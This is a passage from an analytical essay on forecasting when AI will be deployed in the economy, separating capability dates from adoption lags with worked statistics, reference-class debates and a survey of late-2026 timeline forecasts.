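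CPA Practice Advisor's *9 in 10 HR Leaders Regret AI-Driven Layoffs, New Survey Finds* (2026) reports on a survey by the outplacement company Careerminds of 600 human resources leaders who had overseen layoffs in the previous year. Just over 8 percent would take the same approach again, which seems to be the source of "9 in 10", but about half would make only selective changes, such as choosing different jobs to cut. 21.4 percent said AI had fully replaced the jobs without operational problems, 66.1 percent said it had successfully replaced some of them, and 12.3 percent said the layoffs had caused more problems than they solved. The same survey could therefore have supported a headline that nearly nine in ten companies had at least some success.

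Several other figures in circulation are predictions, not counts of what employers have done. TechSpot mentions a forecast by the research firm Forrester that employers would reverse about half of AI-related layoffs, and one by Gartner that half of the companies that cut customer service staff would refill those jobs by 2027.

The best-known figure for failed AI pilots, 95 percent, comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report by MIT's Project NANDA based on 52 interviews, 153 survey responses and some 300 publicly announced projects. In the report, 60 percent of organisations had considered an AI tool built for a specific business purpose, 20 percent had piloted one and 5 percent had put one into use. Most of the 95 percent therefore never ran a pilot. Of the organisations that did, a quarter succeeded, and some of the other pilots may have been unfinished rather than failed. By contrast,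 nearly 40 percent of organisations reported deploying a general-purpose chatbot.

NANDA develops technology for connecting AI agents, so it too had an interest in showing that existing tools fell short. The report is also old for this field. It appeared shortly before the Remote Labor Index, when the best agent could complete one in 40 freelance projects.

McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* (2026) found that 32 percent of respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year, but only 14 percent reported a reduction a year later. Earlier automation forecasts were also right about the direction of change, which came more slowly than expected. Even so, the share of respondents expecting a reduction in the coming year has risen to 39 percent.

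Employers seem to be cutting more jobs because of AI than before. S&P Global subtracts the percentage of businesses reporting fewer staff because of AI from the percentage reporting more. The result was neutral or slightly positive in its previous report and fell to minus five points for the past year.

### The argument that institutions set the pace

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor centred their case for slow change on organisation. They counted electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, so the term does not mean unimportant. They distinguished three stages: the invention of new AI methods, the development of products that use them, and the adoption of those products by people and businesses. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden advance in the laboratory need not change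 the economy suddenly. They expected AI's transformative effects to take decades.

Their November 2026 statement with Rishi Bommasani keeps the main argument but gives more weight to AI's potential. Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They also criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed. For example, AI might find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials would still take years. Some people conclude from this that the benefits will arrive slowly, whereas Kapoor and colleagues want to ask whether regulators could speed up trials and still keep them safe.

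They support their caution about AI research with their own test, in which expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" papers that leading AI agents had written. This result fits Epoch's finding that models struggle with open-ended work, but it is evidence about capability, so it doesn't show that institutions are the main constraint.

The evidence on organisations comes mostly from business. At a private dinner Peck describes, one human resources executive reported inheriting a $10 million bill for AI with no clear account of what it had achieved. Others thought they might have to redesign entire workflows to benefit. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, found that revenue per worker and profit margins had stayed flat at the large American companies in the S&P 500, excluding seven technology giants. Anthropic's filing lists "the natural resistance to change within organizations"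 as an obstacle to its growth.

These observations fit the view that organisations are the bottleneck, as they were when AT&T replaced its operators. But margins would also stay flat if the models weren't yet good enough, or if competition forced companies to pass the savings on to customers. In late 2025 the best agent failed at 97.5 percent of freelance projects, so even companies that adopted AI quickly and willingly could have gained little from it. If models become able to do most such projects and margins and productivity still don't move, that will be stronger evidence that organisations are the bottleneck.

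### Whether AI can do the reorganising

Past machines could not help companies adopt them. A telephone switch connected calls, but it couldn't redesign AT&T's billing or teach customers to dial. The strongest reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that capable AI can do much of the work of adoption itself, by connecting old systems, rewriting software, drafting procedures and training staff. If an established company still refuses to change, a new one can organise itself around AI from the start and take its customers.

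There is evidence for the first part of this reply, though most of it comes from software. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models helped its engineers complete "otherwise-infeasible software migrations", in which a company moves its programs to a new system or language. Tech Jack Solutions relays a more specific case, in which the payments company Stripe used Claude Fable 5 to migrate 50 million lines of code in 24 hours. Stripe estimated that the job would have taken human teams about two months. Old software is one of the main reasons banks and insurers struggle to change, so faster migration removes an important obstacle.

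Using AI to speed up software conversion shortens only the technical part of the delay. Suppose a company needs two years to reorganise, and 40 percent of that time goes on converting software. If AI makes the conversion 60 times as fast, as in Stripe's case, the project still takes more than 14 months. The rest goes on agreeing what the new arrangement should be, negotiating with staff and obtaining approval from regulators. AI can prepare options and documents for these steps, but people still have to accept the result.

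Current models are also only moderately good at running ordinary business processes. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Anthropic lists scores of 53.9 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 51.4 percent for Fable 5.2. The previous Fable model scored 31.4 percent, so this limit may not last long.

Evidence that new companies are bypassing old ones is much thinner. The historical precedent is good, since independent telephone companies ran automatic exchanges years before AT&T did. Anthropic is a young company that has organised its programming around AI, but it sells much of its product to established companies, so its growth depends partly on their willingness to change. Slok found that revenue per worker at big companies outside technology was flat, while one might expect it to be falling if new competitors were already taking a large share of their business. This is only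 weak evidence against bypassing, because a small competitor can grow for years before a company in the S&P 500 notices the loss.

Newcomers can bypass established firms more easily in some industries than in others. A new design studio can immediately offer AI-made work to clients anywhere, who can judge it themselves. A new bank needs a licence, capital and depositors' trust, and a new hospital needs a building and nurses, however well its software works.

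## Turning past cases into a forecast: shift or widen

Because a banking licence can delay the use of AI but not its invention, a forecast of when banks will run on AI has to estimate when a system will be able to do the work, then add the time banks will take to adopt it. Past automation programmes are much better evidence about adoption than about invention.

### Capability date plus deployment lag

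If *C* is the capability date and *L* is the deployment lag at a stated scale, the deployment date *D* is:

*D* = *C* + *L*

Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2026 expects AI to pass a realistic test of handling insurance claims in two years. She expects half of all insurers to use it for most claims four years later, at the end of 2032. If insurers' past projects took 1.5 times as long as planned, she should lengthen the four-year lag between the test and deployment to six years, which moves deployment to the end of 2034. Multiplying the whole forecast, from the end of 2026 to the end of 2032, by 1.5 would move it to the end of 2035. The extra year assumes that AI developers will be late too, and insurers' late projects are no evidence of that.

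Most of the delays in the automation record belong in the lag, *L*. AT&T had a switch good enough to recommend by 1917 and needed another 61 years to finish installing it. Herbert Simon's 1965 forecast and the surveys of AI researchers concern the capability date, *C*. Self-driving cars could go in either, depending on the test for capability. Google gave a driverless ride in 2015 and then spent years making its software reliable. Those years count as lag if the test is a single successful ride, but come before the capability date if the test is a million safe miles. A forecaster can use either test, provided she uses the same one for the old cases and the new forecast.

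The two parts also affect each other. If a capability arrives late, companies will have had longer to prepare for it, so the lag may be shorter. A more capable system might also do more of the work of installing itself. Forecasters can allow for this by estimating one lag for an early capability date and another for a late one.

### A short lag inside the laboratory

An AI company can use a new model in its own research before selling it. It needs no licence or purchasing contract, the work already happens on computers, and its engineers know the model's faults. It might start using the model within weeks, while a hospital could need years to adopt it.

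Developers increasingly use AI systems to build the next versions of those systems, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI R&D work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February, though people still supervised the work in August (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, so it is weaker evidence than an outside count would be.

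The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team from METR, which evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI.

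Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out how uncertain the estimate is. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which AI handles best. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

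Research has weak links too. In a discussion of an analysis by Kwa, a reader considered a case in which researchers spend half their time on non-coding work that no amount of code can replace. Even instant, free coding could then at most double their output. A laboratory can therefore adopt AI quickly and still gain little until AI can also choose experiments and interpret results. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but that judgement covers only one year at one company.

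If the lag inside laboratories is short, slow adoption by banks and hospitals need not delay automated AI research. It could still delay it indirectly, because customers' payments help fund the computers that the research needs. So far, revenue has grown faster than expected. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

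The distinction also resolves some apparent disagreements. Narayanan (2026) argued in *What will be left for us to work on?* that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. That claim is about the lag in the wider economy, so it could be true even if AI took over AI research next year. Narayanan makes an exception for a future break in the pattern, such as AI that repeatedly improves itself.

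### A worked example

In an illustrative example, a forecaster's median estimate is that a certain use of AI will become widespread in four years. She describes her uncertainty with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. This suits waiting times because they can't be negative and are sometimes very long. Her log-standard deviation, the spread of that bell curve, is 0.4, which gives an 80 percent chance that the wait will be between 2.4 and 6.7 years.

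She then finds a reference class of past projects. Their slip factors have a median of 1.5 and a log-standard deviation of 0.5, so about one project in five finished on time or early, and one in ten took more than 2.8 times as long as planned. To apply the class to her forecast, she multiplies the two distributions:

1. The medians multiply, so the new median is 4 × 1.5 = 6 years.
2. If the slip is independent of her original uncertainty, the squares of the log-standard deviations add. The new one is √(0.4² + 0.5²), or about 0.64.
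3. For an 80 percent range, she divides and multiplies the median by e^(1.28 × 0.64), which is about 2.27. The range is 2.6 to 13.6 years.

The chance of widespread use within four years falls from 50 to 26 percent. If she thinks it equally likely that the reference class applies and that her original forecast was right, she can average the two probabilities and get 38 percent.

The table shows the effects of shifting and widening separately. She isolates the shift by assuming that every project slips by a factor of exactly 1.5, and the widening by keeping the spread of 0.5 but setting the median slip to 1.

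| Forecast | Median | 80 percent range | Within 2 years | Within 4 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 years | 2.4–6.7 | 4% | 50% | 1% |
| Shift only | 6 years | 3.6–10.0 | Under 1% | 16% | 10% |
| Widen only | 4 years | 1.8–9.1 | 14% | 50% | 8% |
| Shift and widen | 6 years | 2.6–13.6 | 4% | 26% | 21% |
| Half weight on the class | 4.7 years | 2.5–10.5 | 4% | 38% | 11% |

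Widening alone raises the chance of use within two years from 4 to 14 percent. If past failures mainly show that forecasts are unreliable, they also make an early arrival more likely, even though people often cite them as a reason to relax. When she both shifts and widens, the two effects cancel out over the first two years, and the chance of use in that period stays at 4 percent. Someone preparing for an early arrival would have as much reason to prepare as before, even though the median has moved two years later.

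These rows all leave out projects that never finish. If a tenth of the projects in the reference class never finished, she should multiply every chance of finishing by 0.9. In the row with both the shift and the widening, the chance of finishing within four years would fall to 24 percent and the median would rise to about 6.6 years.

### Counting the same delay twice

A slip factor taken from promoters' deadlines corrects forecasts like theirs, but a forecaster who has studied those deadlines may already have added a margin. Suppose she reached her median of four years by multiplying an estimate of a little over three years by 1.3. Dividing the slip factor of 1.5 by 1.3 leaves a correction of about 1.15. Her median should then rise to 4.6 years rather than 6, and the chance within four years should be 41 percent rather than 26.

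She can also count uncertainty twice. Past planners would not have been certain of their dates either, so some of the variation in their slip factors is uncertainty they would have admitted if asked. If they would have given ranges as wide as hers, and the class has a log-standard deviation of 0.5, her total should also be 0.5, not 0.64, and her 80 percent range would be 3.2 to 11.4 years. This error is hard to detect because few old forecasts include a range.

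Recent AI forecasts show why different groups of forecasters need different corrections. Todd compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well. That implies slip factors between one and three for the leaders and often below one for the other groups.

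The most extreme case is a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median forecast was that AI would solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of those problems in September 2026, which would make the slip factor about 0.06. Multiplying the forecast time by 1.5 would have moved the date to around 2069.

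As with the 2016 survey, checking long-range forecasts this early mostly catches those that were too cautious. Most of these comparisons also concern capability rather than use. One exception is the share of work tasks done with AI's help, which most forecasters expected to be 4 percent by the end of 2025 and was actually 5.7 percent. But forecasters also correctly expected little effect on employment or national output by now, so the evidence doesn't show that they underestimate every stage of deployment.

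The AI Futures Project has already applied a correction of this kind to its own work. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that if progress continued at 65 percent of the pace in their *AI 2027* scenario, the jump from fully automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029 instead of within 2027. Adjusting a later forecast that used this result for the same slip would count it twice. The scenario was also a poor baseline for measuring the team's errors because, as Todd notes, it described the most likely course of events, which came earlier than the team's median.

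### The reference class problem

Every project belongs to many classes, and outcomes differ by class. The insurer's claims system is a corporate IT project, and the typical public-sector IT project took 24 percent longer than planned. It is also an attempt to automate most of an occupation, and such attempts have a much worse reputation. It also uses a current language model, and few projects of that kind have a long enough history to count.

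Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), Alan Hájek argued that a version of it affects both the theory that probabilities are frequencies and other interpretations of probability, except those that offer no guidance for people's beliefs and decisions. He responded by treating conditional probabilities as basic. On this view, the insurer can ask how likely a delay is given that this is an IT project, or given that it automates an occupation, but there is no single chance of delay that depends on neither.

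Forecasters can't simply choose the narrowest reference class, because it contains only the new project, whose outcome is unknown. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff shows how much can depend on the choice of class, using classes as different as invasive species and product recalls to estimate the danger from superhuman AI, not its timing. Different ways of combining and interpreting these classes give estimates from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070.

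Critics call such arguments "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep answering the other's class with one of its own. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which comparison a high or low estimate depends on. This is a good reason to publish several classes, but their average isn't meaningful if most of them are poor matches.

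In his 2021 essay *Taboo "Outside View"*, Daniel Kokotajlo complained that people had stretched the term "outside view" to cover trend extrapolation, deference to experts, loose analogies and even suspicion of claims that sound strange. Research on forecasting supports counting outcomes in a suitable class, but it doesn't automatically support these other habits. Kokotajlo recommended dropping the term and naming the method instead.

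Kokotajlo has a stake in the argument, since critics often use the outside view against short AI timelines like the AI Futures Project's, but the advice is sound. "GM's robots disappointed, so AI will too" is an analogy with one case, and calling it the outside view makes it seem better supported than it is. The same is true of "forecasters underestimated AI in mathematics, so they are underestimating it in hospitals".

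### Steam engines and new employees

One online exchange in 2024 shows how different reference classes can lead to opposite forecasts. It began with a comparison between AI and the steam engine. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712, to pump water out of mines. Factories took more than fifty years to adopt steam engines widely, ships and railways took about a hundred, and farmers were still ploughing with horses two centuries later. Railways even increased the demand for horses at first, because horses carried goods between the station and the farm. On this comparison, AI would take decades to transform the economy.

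But most of those two centuries belong in *C* rather than *L*. Newcomen's engine moved back and forth, which suited a pump but not a grindstone. It also burned so much coal that it paid only where fuel was cheap, and it was far too heavy to move. Steam engines never became light enough for most fields, and the powered tractor took off only with the internal combustion engine. For most of that time, farmers had no practical machine for ploughing, so the steam engine is better evidence that technologies can take a long time to improve than that people are slow to adopt ones that work.

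The opposing reference class in the exchange was skilled immigrants. An educated, enterprising immigrant needs some training on the job but finds useful work within months, without the economy having to reorganise. Sufficiently capable AI might do the same. One participant objected that only exceptional immigrants reach important positions quickly, while most start with whatever work they can get. Employers also know how to hire, supervise and pay people. AI has some of an immigrant's flexibility, but nobody has yet settled who is responsible when it makes a mistake.

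The two sides disagreed partly over whether AI would help workers or replace them. Illustrators may take decades to master new software and work it into their methods, but a customer can stop hiring them in one evening. One participant stopped commissioning decorative letters as soon as an image generator could produce good ones. The lag was close to zero because that customer worked alone, owned the website and could judge the result at a glance. A hospital replacing a radiologist would have none of these advantages.

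The table shows what each class can contribute to a forecast.

| Reference class | Time taken | What it mainly informs |
|---|---|---|
| Steam power on farms | About two centuries without replacing horses | The time needed to improve a machine |
| Electricity in American factories | Two to four decades to raise productivity across the sector | The lag when companies must rebuild their work |
| AT&T's automatic switching | 61 years to the last exchange | The lag for complete coverage |
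| ChatGPT | Two months to 100 million users | The lag before people first try a product |
| A skilled new employee | Weeks or months | The lag for a worker who fits an existing job |

In *AI in 2040*, a podcast episode from the research group Epoch AI, one speaker thought that AI was spreading "extraordinarily fast" and that the expected roadblocks had not appeared so far. This view fits the figures for users and revenue, but we can infer less from it about the later stages, when companies have to rebuild their work.

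A forecaster who can't decide between two reference classes should be careful about averaging them. Suppose she gives equal weight to a class with a lag of about one year and another with a lag of about 20. The average is roughly ten years, which neither class supports. Her forecast should have one peak near one year and another near 20. Uncertainty about which class applies is therefore a reason to widen a forecast, even when each class has a narrow range.

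A forecaster can often improve her forecast by choosing a reference class for each job according to what could delay its automation. Humanoid robots are relevant to jobs that need new machines, and driverless cars are relevant to jobs where mistakes take effect at once, though Paul Christiano thought driving was a poor guide to AI in general. Writing advertisements involves neither problem, so a long delay in driverless cars should hardly affect a forecast for copywriters.

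### Forecasts from late 2026

Recent forecasts of advanced AI run from 2027 to 2050, but they don't all date the same event.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Capability or deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | A superhuman AI researcher, probably in 2027 | Capability |
| Lifland and colleagues | 35 to 65 percent chance before 2028 of AI able to automate all white-collar work | Capability |
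| Shane Legg | 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 | Capability |
| Ege Erdil | About a 20 percent chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 | Capability |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation, with a median of 2040 | Deployment, on the most natural reading |
| LEAP forecasting panel | Artificial general intelligence (AGI), with a median of 2050 | Capability, within a cost limit |

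The AI Futures Project forecasts when an AI system will count as a superhuman AI researcher, which could happen before any company has dismissed its human researchers. The slow adoption of factory robots therefore gives almost no reason to move the date. Even a large slip would move it by only months, because the forecast is so short. One of the simple models that Lifland and colleagues used gives September 2027, ten months after they published. If progress ran at 75 percent of the expected pace, the date would be around the end of 2027, and at half the expected pace it would be July 2028.

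The case for widening is stronger. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's report that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. The surprise moved their forecast earlier, but it also showed that their model could be badly wrong within a few months. Their several methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. That agreement is less reassuring because METR's estimate was the largest single influence on their forecast and several methods depend on data from the same company.

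The forecast is also conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown. If someone gives it a 60 percent chance without a slowdown, and a 25 percent chance to a slowdown long enough to push it past 2027, the overall chance is 0.6 × 0.75, or 45 percent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent and separates the date of a capability from the date of its effects on the physical world. The automation record can help forecast the physical effects, but a government's decision to restrict AI research is a different kind of delay.

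Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 at 50 percent. He uses the term to mean an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes the proposed test. A system would have to pass a broad set of such tasks, and then teams of people with full access to it would have to spend months looking for weaknesses and find none.

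This is a stricter test than a demonstration, so a system that passed it should have fewer hidden faults left to delay deployment. It would still need customers, permission and, for physical jobs, robotic hardware. Because searching for weaknesses takes time, a system could be good enough to pass months before anyone could confirm it.

The label "AGI" can cover very different things. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee 2026) compares two uses of it. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* predicts "AGI 2027" without defining it, so nobody can say whether the forecast concerns capability or deployment. LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute, defines AGI as a system that outperforms experts in the top tenth of their field on 90 percent of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. That definition is clearly about capability,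 although the cost limit brings it closer to something companies would buy.

The panel answered in April and May 2026, months before METR's report. Superforecasters and experts have recently expected AI capabilities to arrive later than they did, so their record is, if anything, a reason to move the panel's 2050 estimate earlier. The disappointing history of factory robots is not a good reason to move it later, because that history is evidence about promoters' plans for machines, while the 2050 estimate is a cautious group's forecast about software.

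Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated these questions with Kokotajlo in November. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), they disagree mainly about the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil puts it at about 20 percent and Kokotajlo above 50. They differ over whether AI can keep making AI research more efficient with a fixed stock of computers, so that years of progress fit into months, and a history of factories that fell behind schedule can't settle that question.

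Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but Patel's introduction to the debate does not define "full automation". If it means that machines do all the work, the date includes the time needed to build robots, reorganise companies and automate the last tasks, so the record of past automation is directly relevant to it. If it means only that machines could do all the work, putting them to use would take more years after that date.

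Either way, Erdil's forecast probably allows for many of the difficulties in that record. The *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* describes an earlier discussion in which Erdil cited Moravec's paradox and AI's trouble with routine tasks, and expected American growth above 5 percent a year only around 2055 to 2060. Erdil also told the Dwarkesh Podcast that automating literally everything people do remotely was about 30 years away. Multiplying the 14 years from 2026 to 2040 by 1.5 would move the date to 2047, but much of that correction would count difficulties Erdil has already allowed for. Widening the forecast is easier to justify, because when a forecast depends on the last few tasks, the true date could be decades later than 2040 or up to 14 years earlier.

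The dates 2027 and 2040 are compatible if the first is for a capability and the second is for its deployment. Someone who accepts both is forecasting a lag of 13 years. AT&T took about that long to convert a third of its network to automatic switching after recommending the technology.
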